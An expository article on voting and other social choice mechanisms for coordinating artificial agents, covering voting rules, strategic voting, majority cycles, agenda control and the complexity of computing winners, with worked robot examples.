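# Voting and other social choice mechanisms for coordinating artificial agents, and how they fail

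## How a group of agents can settle a joint action by a vote

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision. Economists and political scientists developed it for elections and committees, and computer scientists have since applied it to groups of artificial agents. An agent here is a program that chooses actions, such as a robot controller, a planner, or a language model with tools. *Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?* (Walsh, 2011) describes the basic arrangement, in which agents that act together state their preferences on a ballot and a voting rule picks the joint action.

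The telecommunications company Nokia describes a warehouse where robots from several companies work side by side. One robot finds an unidentified object blocking a common area. The robots could store it somewhere for now or put it in the dumpster, but they must all follow the same plan. Suppose there are twenty robots and three plans. Plan A is to leave the object by the loading dock, plan B is to carry it to a spare bay, and plan C is to put it in the dumpster. Each robot's program ranks the plans by the detours and delays they would cause its owner. Saying that an agent "prefers" a plan means only that its program ranks the plan higher. The proportions below come from a worked example by Nokia with 100 voters.

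| Number of robots | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | A | B | C |
| 8 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | B | A |

This list of everyone's preferences is called the *profile*. A *voting rule* takes a profile and returns a chosen alternative. Under the most familiar rule, plurality, each robot names one plan and the plan with the most votes wins. Plan A wins with nine votes, although eleven of the twenty robots rank it last.

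*Pairwise majority* compares two alternatives by how many agents rank each above the other. Plan B beats A by eleven to nine and C by seventeen to three. An alternative that beats every other is a *Condorcet winner*, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. Some profiles have none because majorities can form a cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X.

So far every robot has cast a *sincere ballot*, one that states its true preferences. The three robots in the last row get their worst outcome by voting sincerely. If two of them name B instead of C, B wins by ten votes to nine, and both are better off. Both false ballots are needed, since A and B would tie with only one. This is *manipulation*, casting a false ballot that gets the voter an outcome it prefers to the one a sincere ballot would give. Designers can try to discourage manipulation with payments or with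 checks on who is voting. A voting rule together with anything else that shapes incentives is a *mechanism*.

### The five steps

Counting votes is a small part of settling a joint action. Someone has to generate the alternatives, each agent has to assess them and report its assessment, the voting rule has to pick a winner, and the agents have to carry it out. *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents* (Ephrati and Rosenschein, 1991) covers nearly all of these steps for three agents that rearrange toy blocks and want different final arrangements.

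The list of candidates can determine the outcome before anyone votes. If no robot in the warehouse had thought of the spare bay, the object would have gone into the dumpster by eleven votes to nine. Ephrati and Rosenschein build their list by pooling every condition that appears in any agent's goal, then keeping each set of conditions that can all hold at once and to which no other pooled condition can be added. Every agent's full goal is then part of at least one candidate, and the list also includes compromises between goals.

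At the assessment step, an agent can misjudge what an alternative is worth to it. Even when no agent makes a mistake, how they measure worth can strongly affect the outcome. In the blocks example, the three goals are two, three and four moves from the starting position, and each agent values its goal at that number. The group picks the arrangement with the highest total declared worth. If each agent gives full value to arrangements that meet its goal completely and zero to all others, the third agent gets everything it wanted and the other two get nothing. Ephrati and Rosenschein also try a subtler measure, in which an agent subtracts the number of moves still needed to reach its goal from the goal's value. With the same goals and voting rule, the winner is now a compromise one move away from all three goals. It is worth 1, 2 and 3 to the three agents, a total of 6, against 5 for the third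 agent's favourite.

Reports can be false, fail to arrive, or reveal information that an agent's owner would rather keep private. Ephrati and Rosenschein took up the privacy problem in later work. In *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents*, they listed it as a drawback of their scheme, along with the need for a central agent to count the votes. The voting rule can also return a tie, or a plan that most agents rank last, as plurality did in the warehouse example.

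Finally, an agent might not do its share of the winning plan. Agents have a reason to understate their benefit if those that declare the most must do more of the work, even though that division seems fair. Ephrati and Rosenschein therefore require the group to fix the shares before the vote, most simply by making them equal. They did not solve the problem of enforcement, and worried that an agent might keep joining new voting groups to escape its debts.

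### Planners, negotiation and auctions

A group could skip the vote and let one central planner compute the best plan for everybody. Ephrati and Rosenschein considered this because the program that generates their candidates could also pick the best one. But the planner has to rely on the agents to report their own goals truthfully. In the blocks example, the first agent could add two invented conditions to its declared goal, and the planner would then select an arrangement worth 2 to that agent instead of 1.

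Agents that all serve one owner have less reason to lie, but the planner still has to take in everything they know. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *DynaHMRC* that a single language model scheduling a robot team reasons worse as the team grows and reports accumulate. In their system, each robot instead proposes a division of labour, and the robots elect a leader by plurality vote, whose proposal then guides the team.

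In distributed artificial intelligence, the branch of AI that deals with several programs acting in one environment, agents usually settled a joint action by negotiation. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish the protocol, which fixes the permitted deals and the order of offers and counter-offers, from the strategy, which determines what an agent offers. They compare the protocol to the rules of chess and the strategy to a player's way of choosing a move.

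Voting entered the field in 1991 as a substitute for negotiation. Ephrati and Rosenschein reasoned that once the agents' preferences and the standard for a good outcome are known, finding the best outcome is just computation, and that negotiation helps by revealing the preferences. A vote could reveal them more directly if agents had reason to vote truthfully. To give them one, Ephrati and Rosenschein borrowed the Clarke tax, a charge on agents whose reports change the result. Their argument assumes, as they acknowledged in a footnote, that preferences do not change during the negotiation. But if an agent learns from another's offer that the spare bay is flooded, its ranking ought to change, and a single round of ballots gives it no chance to find out. Voting also binds the losers, whereas a party to a negotiation can normally refuse a deal.

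An auction is closer to a vote, since it too turns sealed reports into an outcome by a fixed rule. In *Consenting Agents*, Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagine a telephone that collects bids from three long-distance carriers, at 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute, and gives the call to the cheapest. The two losing carriers have no further part in the call, whereas all twenty robots in the warehouse are bound by the result of their vote. Auctions also usually involve money. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer notes that people expect a winning bidder to pay, while voting is used where no money changes hands. A ranked ballot therefore shows the order of an agent's preferences but not their strength. A robot that would lose an hour under plan A and a robot that would lose ten seconds can submit the same ranking. The Clarke tax has features of both an auction and a vote, because it attaches payments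 to a vote.

### Voting on partial plans

Agents can list every complete plan before voting when there are only three ways to move a box, but this is impractical for a delivery schedule with dozens of actions, because the number of possible plans grows too quickly. *Multi-agent planning as search for a consensus that maximizes social welfare* (Ephrati and Rosenschein, 1994) proposes that agents instead build the plan by voting on one joint action at a time. They then don't have to list the possible end states beforehand or reveal their preferences in full.

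In *A Flexible Coupling Approach to Multi-Agent Planning under Incomplete Information* (Torreño, Onaindia and Sapena, 2015), planning agents vote on partial plans. A partial plan contains some actions, some constraints on their order, and "open goals", which are conditions that no action yet brings about. In the paper's main example, two transport agencies and a warehouse must deliver a finished product to one city and raw material to another. Neither agency's trucks can go everywhere, so the agents depend on each other.

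The agents start from an empty plan. In each round one agent holds a "baton", which passes to the next agent afterwards. The round then runs as follows:

1. Each agent that can achieve the current open goal extends the plan with its own planning program and sends its proposals to the others.
2. Each agent estimates the quality of the proposals and votes for the one it rates best.
3. The proposal with the most votes becomes the new base plan, and the baton holder breaks any tie.
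4. If open goals remain, the baton holder selects the next one.

In the first round of the example, only one agency can bring the product to its final city. It proposes ten extensions, and the other two agents propose nothing.

All the agents run the same kind of planning algorithm, but they can disagree because each sees only the parts of a plan that involve information shared with it. An extension that looks good to the warehouse may look poor to a haulier. Before the group stops, every agent has to confirm that it sees no open goals. The losing proposals stay in the pool, and the agents can vote for them in a later round. A bad choice may therefore waste time without ruining the plan, whereas the warehouse robots cannot undo their choice once the object is in the crusher.

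In Torreño and colleagues' tests on ten transport problems, groups of two to six agents with partial views found plans with exactly as many actions, and the same duration, as those of a single planner with complete information. This is a good result, but the plans were short, at nine to seventeen actions. The experiment also compared whole systems, so the results don't show how much of the success came from the vote and how much from the planning algorithm.

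### Conflicting goals and shared goals

The robots in the warehouse disagree because their owners have different interests. Robots with a single owner can disagree too, for instance about which plan will clear the aisle soonest. A mechanism that works well in one case may work poorly in the other, even if the ballots are identical.

Rosenschein and Zlotkin distinguish what they call distributed problem solving from multi-agent systems by who designed the agents. In distributed problem solving, one designer can shape the preferences of every agent, and will program them to vote sincerely if the designer finds that this is best for the group. In multi-agent systems, the agents come from different designers, so nobody can shape all their preferences. The most anyone can do is write rules that give self-interested agents a reason to behave well. Ephrati and Rosenschein (1996), in *Deriving consensus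 in multiagent systems*, also assume that the designers of the environment set the rules and that every builder is then free to build its own agent as it likes.

When agents have conflicting goals, a vote may have no correct answer. In Nokia's example, trucks driving in a platoon need a common speed, but their owners differ on fuel costs, wear and the urgency of the delivery. Zlotkin and Rosenschein would judge a mechanism for such a case partly by whether another outcome would be better for one agent and worse for none, whether any agent could gain by departing from the recommended strategy, and how much computing and communication the procedure needs. They also prefer mechanisms that have no central decision maker and treat the agents alike.

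When agents share a goal, there is usually a correct answer, and a vote succeeds if the group finds it. In swarm robotics, for example, robots must agree on some fact about their surroundings, such as which of two colours covers more of the floor. A robot might adopt the opinion of one random neighbour, or the majority opinion among its neighbours. *Learning from Evolution* (2024) describes the trade-off in this field as one between speed and accuracy. Success depends on how good the robots' sensors are and whether the robots make the same mistakes at the same time, while lying is rarely a concern.

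Many real systems combine shared and private goals. The planning agents of Torreño and colleagues share a set of goals that the final plan has to meet, but each agent may also have private goals that it would like to achieve. When such an agent votes, it is partly judging the plan and partly pursuing its own interests, and nobody can tell from the ballot how much each contributed.

### When the voters are programs

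Most voting theory is written with human voters in mind. Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that game theory, a related field, fits computers better than people. It assumes that a player adopts a complete set of rules of behaviour before the game and then sticks to them, which is roughly what a conventional program does but not how people usually behave.

Programs are also better placed than people to manipulate a vote. Nokia warns that software agents can put great computing capacity into complex strategies, especially when the rules are subtle or there are many options. Once an expert has written a good manipulation routine, any number of agents can run it. Owners can also copy agents to gain votes. Under plurality, the owner of the three robots that favour the dumpster could win outright by adding seven copies.

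Even when they vote honestly, ten agents that run on the same model and receive the same information may provide little more evidence than one. People also share prejudices, but seldom as completely as two copies of one program do.

Artificial agents also have advantages as voters. Grandi (2018), in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, observes that they could use voting methods too complex or unintuitive for people, including repeated elections in search of wider agreement. Programs do not get bored by repeated rounds. An agent's owner can also test it on thousands of invented profiles and, if it is conventional software, read the code that fills in the ballot. A language model has no such code, so its owner has to rely mostly on tests. Rival companies are unlikely to let each other inspect their robots in either way, so the voting mechanism has to provide the safeguards that an audit would provide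 within a single firm.

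## The main voting rules and how they turn ballots into a choice

Voting rules differ in what the agents report and in how the rule counts the reports. A ballot may contain the name of one option, a set of acceptable options, a complete ranking, or a number for each option. To compare the rules, suppose that nine robots have to choose among three plans:

| Number of robots | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
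|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

### Rules that count places on the ballot

*Plurality* counts only first choices, so A wins with four votes against three for C and two for B, even though five of the nine robots rank it last.

*Instant runoff* takes full rankings and counts them in rounds. In each round, every ballot counts for its highest-ranked remaining plan. A plan with more than half of the ballots wins. Otherwise, the plan with the fewest ballots drops out and a new round begins. B has only two first places, so it drops out in the first round. Its two ballots pass to C, which then beats A by five to four. All nine robots rank B first or second, but B drops out before its seven second places can count.

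The *Borda* rule gives each option points according to its place on each ballot. With *m* options, a first place is worth *m* − 1 points and each lower place is worth one point less, so with three plans the places are worth 2, 1 and 0. A gets 8 points from its four first places. B gets 4 points from its two first places and 7 from its seven second places, for a total of 11. C gets 6 points from its three first places and 2 from its two second places, for a total of 8, so B wins.

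Under *approval* voting, each agent marks the options it finds acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. The rankings in the table don't determine which options each robot will mark, so any of the three plans could win. If every robot approves only its favourite, A wins with four marks. If every robot approves its top two, B wins with nine. If B's two supporters also approve C and the others approve only their favourites, C wins with five. Whoever builds an agent therefore has to decide what approval means. One builder might have a robot approve any plan that delays it by less than a minute, and another might have it approve any plan better than average. This problem doesn't arise if agents really have only two levels of preference, acceptable and unacceptable. In that case, the approval winner also wins or ties every pairwise comparison.

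### Rules that compare options in pairs

Plan B beats A by five to four and C by six to three, so B is the Condorcet winner. C beats A by five to four. Several rules use only these pairwise comparisons.

*Copeland's* rule scores each option by its pairwise wins minus its losses. B scores 2, C scores 0 and A scores −2. *Minimax* picks the option whose largest defeat is smallest. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2025) measures defeats by margin, the number of voters on one side of a comparison minus the number on the other. B has no defeats, so it wins. A loses twice by a margin of one, and C loses once by a margin of three, so A comes second under minimax but last under Copeland.

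Borda scores can also be calculated from the pairwise counts. Five robots prefer B to A and six prefer B to C, so B gets 11 points. Because Borda adds these counts together, a big win over one option can make up for a narrow loss to another. Suppose three of five robots rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. B wins with seven points to A's six, even though a majority of the robots rank A first.

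Some rules combine the two ideas. Black's rule picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Nanson's rule repeatedly removes every option with a below-average Borda score. In the nine-robot example the average is 9, so the rule removes both A and C at once. A Condorcet winner always has an above-average score, so Nanson's rule never removes it.

*Kemeny's* rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, returns a ranking of all the options. It measures the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs they put in opposite order, and chooses the ranking with the smallest total distance to the ballots. For the ranking B, C, A, the count is as follows:

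- The four robots with A over B over C disagree on two pairs each, which adds 8.
- The three robots with C over B over A disagree on one pair each, which adds 3.
- The two robots with B over C over A disagree on nothing.

B, C, A has a total distance of 11, and the other five rankings have totals from 12 to 16, so B, C, A wins and the group carries out B. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, gives an equivalent count based on majorities. For each pair that a ranking puts in the opposite order to the majority, the majority's margin is added to the ranking's penalty. B, C, A has no penalty. A, B, C goes against two majorities with a margin of one each, so its penalty is 2, which is the difference between its total distance of 13 and the minimum of 11. When majorities form a cycle, every ranking goes against at least one of them, and Kemeny's rule chooses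 a ranking with the smallest total penalty.

Charles Dodgson proposed another rule in 1876. It counts the swaps of neighbouring options on the ballots needed to make each option a Condorcet winner, and picks the option that needs the fewest. B needs none, and A and C need two each. Ranked pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle also elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, but differ from the rules above in how they handle cycles.

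### Score ballots and comparing utilities

Since rankings do not show how strong a preference is, some rules use a *score ballot* instead. Each agent gives every option a number, and the option with the highest total usually wins. Ephrati and Rosenschein's block-moving agents voted this way, declaring what each arrangement was worth to them.

The information that rankings leave out can change which plan is best for the group. Suppose that each robot's favourite plan saves it ten minutes and its last choice saves it none. If B saves nine minutes for each of the seven robots that rank it second, and C saves one minute for each of the two that rank it second, then B saves the group 83 minutes, A saves 40 and C saves 32. If B instead saves one minute for each of those seven robots, and C saves nine for each of those two, then C saves 48 minutes, A saves 40 and B saves 27. The rankings are the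 same in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings must give the same answer in both, and in at least one case another plan would have saved more time.

This waste is called *distortion*. Kampouridis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems for Computational Economics and Finance*, define it as the worst-case ratio between the highest total value available to the group and the total value of the option the rule chose. In the second case, Borda, Copeland and minimax all pick B, and the ratio is 48 to 27, or about 1.8. Kampouridis and colleagues also studied rules in which each agent submits a ranking and then answers a few questions about its values, and found a trade-off between the number of questions and the distortion.

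Adding up minutes makes sense because a minute is the same length for every robot. Programs' utilities often have no common unit. If a builder multiplies all of a robot's utilities by sixty, the robot still chooses the same plans when it acts alone, so its behaviour doesn't show which scale is right. But in a vote, one robot reporting in seconds could outweigh the other eight combined if they report in minutes.

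One remedy is to rescale each ballot so that the agent's best option gets one and its worst gets zero. This removes the units, but it assumes that the difference between best and worst matters equally to every agent. A robot that stands to lose an hour then has no more influence than one that stands to lose ten seconds. An owner of a fleet can avoid the problem by programming every robot to report losses in the same unit. Separate owners can agree on a unit too, but each still has a reason to exaggerate.

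### Properties of the rules

With only two options, all the rules above that use rankings give the same result as a simple majority vote. The mathematician Kenneth May showed in 1952 why this is hard to improve on. For an odd number of agents, majority vote is the only rule that always returns a single winner and satisfies three conditions:

- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if two agents exchange ballots.
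- *Neutrality*: if two options trade places on every ballot, they trade places in the result.
- *Monotonicity*: a winning option still wins if an agent moves it up on its ballot and changes nothing else.

The proof is by contradiction. Any other rule would let the smaller side win at least once. Suppose A wins with four votes against five for B, and then one robot switches from B to A. By monotonicity A must still win, now by five to four. But the new profile is the old one with the names of the plans exchanged, so by anonymity and neutrality B must win with four votes, as A did before. This contradicts A's win. The same argument works for any numbers of votes.

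With three or more options, many rules satisfy these conditions, apart from ties. All the rules in the table below treat agents alike and options alike, so the comparison is based on other properties. A rule is *Condorcet consistent* if it elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

| Rule | Winner among the nine robots' plans | Condorcet consistent | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | No | Yes |
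| Approval | A, B or C | No | Yes |
| Borda | B | No | Yes |
| Instant runoff | C | No | No |
| Copeland | B | Yes | Yes |
| Minimax | B | Yes | Yes |
| Kemeny | B | Yes | Yes |

Instant runoff violates monotonicity, because ranking a winning plan higher on some ballots can make it lose. Suppose seventeen robots are choosing among plans A, B and C. Six rank A over B over C, four B over C over A, five C over A over B, and two B over A over C. C has the fewest first places and drops out, its five ballots pass to A, and A beats B by eleven to six. Now suppose the last two robots receive good news about plan A and move it to first place. A then has eight first places, C has five and B has four. B drops out, its four ballots pass to C, and C beats A by nine to eight. This is a serious flaw for agents that keep updating their estimates, since a winning plan can lose when new information makes some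 of them rank it higher.

Condorcet consistency also has drawbacks. If two depots vote separately under plurality or Borda and both choose plan B, B also wins when they pool their ballots, because the points add up. No Condorcet-consistent rule guarantees this when there are three or more options. With four or more options and enough agents, every Condorcet-consistent rule that always returns a single winner also has profiles in which an agent would do better to abstain than to vote sincerely. Under Dodgson's rule, the winner can even change if an operator replaces every agent with the same number of copies.

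Whether a group should insist on the Condorcet winner depends on what the vote is for. In the five-robot example, a majority wants A, but no robot ranks B, the Borda winner, last. The majority has a good case if A would merely inconvenience the two robots that rank it last, but B is probably the better plan if A would stop their work. The rankings don't show how badly A would affect those two robots.

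### Ties

Equal treatment makes some ties unavoidable. Suppose three robots rank A over B over C, three rank B over C over A, and three rank C over A over B. The plans are in the same position, so a rule that treats robots alike and plans alike has no basis for picking one. The economist Hervé Moulin studied rules that treat agents and options equally and never pick an option when everyone prefers the same alternative to it. He proved that every such rule must tie on some sets of ballots whenever the number of agents is divisible by some number from two up to the number of options, as with nine robots and three plans. With seven robots and three plans, some of these rules never tie, though Copeland's still can.

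Every way of breaking a tie has a drawback. A fixed order favours the plans listed first. A casting vote favours the agent that holds it, such as the baton holder in Torreño and colleagues' planning system. A lottery favours nobody in advance, and Holliday and colleagues use one in their simulated committees of 5 to 21 voters. But if each robot counts the ballots for itself, they must all use the same random draw, or they may carry out different plans.

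In instant runoff, options can also tie for last place in a round, and which one is dropped can decide the election. One solution is to try every way of breaking these ties and declare a tie among all the options that win at least once. This treats the options fairly, but the number of cases can grow very quickly.

### What the agents have to report

*Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) compares voting rules by how many bits the voters must send in the worst case, using the most efficient protocol for each rule. With *n* agents and *m* options, plurality needs the fewest, on the order of *n* log *m*, and approval needs about *nm*. Borda, Copeland and ranked pairs need the most, on the order of *nm* log *m*, which is the same order as sending every ranking in full. A robot choosing among a thousand plans would send about 10 bits under plurality, 1,000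 under approval and 8,530 for a complete ranking.

Instant runoff needs far fewer bits than a full ranking if the agents reveal their preferences step by step:

1. Every agent names its favourite option.
2. If no option has a majority, the counter removes the one with the fewest supporters.
3. Only the supporters of that option name a new favourite among those that remain.
4. The second and third steps repeat until an option has a majority.

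When *k* options remain, the weakest option has at most *n*/*k* supporters, so few agents have to reply in the early rounds. Over all rounds, the replies total on the order of *n*(log *m*)² bits. For a thousand plans, this averages fewer than 50 bits per robot, although the count could take nearly a thousand rounds.

Conitzer and Sandholm could not rule out a method that needs less communication. De Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026), in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*, proved that any saving is at most a constant factor. They constructed a large family of profiles that all have the same winner, but where some mixture of the ballots from any two profiles has a different winner. If the robots' messages were the same for two of these profiles, they would also be the same for the mixture, and the counter would announce the wrong winner. The messages therefore have to be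 long enough to be different for every profile in the family. The communication needed falls to the order of *n* log *m* when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie on a line and each agent likes them less the further they are from its favourite point in either direction.

De Panafieu and colleagues argue that communication matters more than computation in practice, because people have to do the communicating while machines do the computing. This argument is weaker when the voters are machines too. A ranking of a thousand plans fits into about a kilobyte, a negligible load for most networks, but working out the ranking can take much more work. If a robot simulates each plan to estimate its delay, it has to run a thousand simulations even to name its favourite, so plurality saves it very little work. If an agent can only judge plans two at a time, it needs 999 comparisons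 to find its favourite, but a full ranking can take more than 8,500.

A group that only wants to find a Condorcet winner does not need full rankings. With 1,000 plans, it can hold a knockout tournament of pairwise majority votes, which leaves one plan after 999 votes. It then needs at most 990 more votes to compare that plan with the ones it has not yet faced. If the plan loses or ties any of these votes, there is no Condorcet winner.

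### Computing the winner

Most voting rules need only simple arithmetic to turn ballots into a choice. *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules* (2016) lists plurality, approval and Borda among the rules whose winners a computer can find in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Kemeny's rule is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can solve every case of it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The paper also shows that, although approval voting is easy to compute and sorts options into two classes, a related rule that sorts them into three is NP-hard.

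With two agents, Kemeny's rule is easy to compute, because either agent's own ballot is an optimal ranking. Researchers showed in 2001 that it is hard for four agents and for every larger even number, but the case of three remained open until July 2026. Peters then settled it with a proof that GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, a language model, found after about four hours of work. Peters simplified the proof with the help of language models, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. The proof converts a known hard problem, splitting a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them, into an election with three voters. A fast method for Kemeny's rule would therefore give a fast method for the network problem too. It follows that the rule is hard for any fixed number of agents from three upwards.

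Finding the winner under Dodgson's rule is also NP-hard. One can prove that a plan needs at most two swaps by showing them. Proving that it has won also requires showing that no other plan needs fewer, and no short proof of that is known in general. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe proved in *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections* that finding the winner is as hard as any problem a computer could solve quickly if it could get instant answers to one batch of NP questions. The same is true of Kemeny's rule.

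These results concern the worst case as the number of options grows, but many groups of agents choose among only a few. Three plans have only six possible rankings. Twenty have more than two quintillion, but a method that builds up the best ranking for larger and larger sets of plans has to handle only about a million sets. For longer lists, a group can use an approximation, such as the ballot with the smallest total distance to the others. Its total distance from the ballots is at most twice that of the Kemeny ranking, and for the nine robots it is the Kemeny ranking. The agents have to agree on the approximation beforehand, because different approximations can produce different winners from the same ballots.

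## Majority cycles and control of the agenda

The smallest majority cycle needs only three agents and three options:

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Agents 1 and 3 prefer plan A to plan B, agents 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and agents 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each agent has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever plan the group chooses, two of the three agents prefer the same alternative. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

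### How often cycles occur

If each agent draws one of the six possible rankings of A, B and C at random, three agents can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. In a cycle, the first agent can have any ranking, the second must have one of the two rotations of that ranking, and the third must have the other. That makes 6 × 2 × 1 = 12 profiles, or about 5.6%. The probability of a cycle rises to about 8.8% with very many agents. Adding options has a larger effect than adding agents. In simulations with 25 agents, about 8% of profiles had no Condorcet winner with three options, 24% with five and 48% with ten.

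*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) applies the same kind of model to preferences among a language model's possible responses. As the number of responses grows, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially. The proof divides the responses into separate groups of three, each with a fixed chance of forming a cycle. With three agents that chance is 1 in 18, so the probability of a cycle among thirty responses is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or 44%. Such a cycle does no harm if there is a Condorcet winner, since that response beats every member of the cycle.

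Public elections almost always have a Condorcet winner, as Todd and Volić found in *BallotRank* (2026):

| Data | Number of elections | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

The online polls are the best guide to a team of agents because they are small. Those with a Condorcet winner had 33 ballots and nine options on average. Some of the others lacked one because of ties, which are common in small groups, rather than cycles. Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, found cycles in 17% of polls with at least ten votes and in 2.1% of those with at least a hundred. The subject of the vote also matters. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86% of all the elections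 had a Condorcet winner, but only 37% of those that ranked cities did.

Random rankings can mislead because they assume that the agents have no common leanings. Almost every pairwise vote is then close, so chance can easily produce a cycle. If most agents lean the same way on each pair, cycles become rare as the group grows. Agents built on the same model may well lean the same way.

Cycles can be more common when voters' interests conflict than when their rankings are random. Suppose three robots vote on how to divide an hour of charging time. A division of 30, 30 and 0 minutes loses to 0, 40 and 20, which loses to 20, 0 and 40, which loses to the first division. However they divide the hour, two robots can gain by taking time from the third.

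Nobody appears to have counted majority cycles in working teams of artificial agents. The closest study measured cycles within single agents. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven language models to compare fifty items two at a time, on each of four subjects. They repeated every comparison with different wordings and in both orders. In one task, the models decided which of two people a runaway car should hit. One model chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured choosing the old woman over the athlete.

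The main test in this experiment was stricter than a search for cycles. If a model chooses A over B and B over C, each at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. A model that chose A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time, would fail the test even though its choices form no cycle. Every model's failures were larger than random noise around a single ranking could explain. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several consistent rankings, so its combined choices can form a cycle just as a group's can. They estimated between one and nearly five rankings, depending on the model and the task. Where the estimate was one, a mixture of rankings does not explain the inconsistency.

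If a voting agent built on a language model ranks plans by asking the model to compare them in pairs, the answers may contain a cycle before any other agent has voted. The agent's ballot then depends on which comparisons it makes and in what order.

### How an agenda exploits a cycle

Three agents have to choose among four plans:

| Agent | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q | S | R |
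| 2 | R | P | Q | S |
| 3 | S | R | P | Q |

The group starts with P and compares it with R, S and Q in turn, keeping the winner each time. Agents 2 and 3 prefer R to P, agents 1 and 3 prefer S to R, and agents 1 and 2 prefer Q to S. The group ends up with Q, although all three agents prefer P to Q. If someone now proposes P again, it wins unanimously and the group is back where it began, so the group will never stop if it keeps accepting any option that a majority prefers to the current one.

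With a different order of votes, any of the four plans can win:

| Order of comparison | Winner |
|---|---|
| P, R, S, Q | Q |
| Q, P, R, S | S |
| S, P, Q, R | R |
| R, S, P, Q | P |

An *agenda setter*, an agent that controls which plans come to a vote and when, can therefore pick the winner if it knows the others' rankings. In a team of programs, the agenda setter could be the planner that generates the proposals or the server that queues them.

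So far, each agent has voted for whichever of the two plans it prefers. Agents that know the whole agenda and each other's rankings can do better by reasoning backwards. In the first order, Q will win the last vote against S but lose it against P or R. A vote for S over R is therefore in effect a vote for Q over R, and agents 2 and 3 will reject it. Foreseeing this, the group treats the first vote as a choice between P and R, and R wins.

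*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows that foresight may not protect voters when the setter can choose each proposal after seeing the last result. Its main example uses the same preferences as above, under other names. The setter has no vote and ranks Q first, then S, R and P. Plan P is the default, the plan that stands if no proposal passes. In each of three rounds, the setter proposes its favourite among the plans that a majority prefers to the current default. The table shows where the group ends up if everyone reasons correctly.

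| Rounds left | Default is P | Default is R | Default is S | Default is Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | S | Q | Q |
| 2 | S | Q | Q | Q |
| 3 | Q | Q | Q | Q |

Each row follows from the one above it. With two rounds left and P as the default, the setter proposes R. Accepting R leads to S and rejecting it leads to R, so agents 1 and 3, who prefer S to R, accept. With three rounds left, accepting R leads to Q and rejecting it leads to S, so agents 1 and 2 accept. The group then reaches Q after two more votes. No agent has made a mistake, yet all three would have been better off keeping P.

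Ali and colleagues call a problem manipulable if, for every plan except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. If a problem is manipulable and there are enough rounds, the setter gets its favourite from any starting point. Problems of dividing a resource are manipulable, and so is any problem to which the setter can add side payments.

### The McKelvey and Schofield theorems

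A list of four plans may or may not contain a majority cycle, but cycles are almost unavoidable when plans can vary continuously in two or more respects, such as a meeting point's two coordinates. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) shows that if each agent has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it, a finite series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other, unless some point is unbeaten in pairwise majority votes. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extends the result to almost any continuous preferences, provided no two agents' preferences coincide locally.

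An unbeaten point requires a rare symmetry. With an odd number of agents at different ideal points, one agent's ideal point must be the unbeaten point, and the others must pair off on exactly opposite sides of it. A slight shift in one agent's ideal point can break this symmetry. On a single line the middle ideal point always wins, which is why single-peaked preferences rule out cycles.

For example, three robots have to agree on a meeting point. Their ideal points, in metres, are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 3), and the current plan is to meet at (2, 1).

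| Meeting point | Robot 1's distance | Robot 2's distance | Robot 3's distance | Votes for the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.00 | |
| (2, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | Robots 1 and 2 |
| Just inside (−0.77, 1.85) | 2.00 | 5.11 | 3.00 | Robots 1 and 3 |
| Just inside (4.13, 5.11) | 6.57 | 5.11 | 3.00 | Robots 2 and 3 |

The setter finds each of the last two proposals by reflecting the current meeting point across the line through two robots' ideal points, then moving the result slightly closer to the line. The reflection is the same distance from each of those ideal points as the current meeting point, so the slightly closer point is better for both robots, though by too little to show in the rounded distances. After three votes, the meeting point is farther from all three ideal points than it was at the start.

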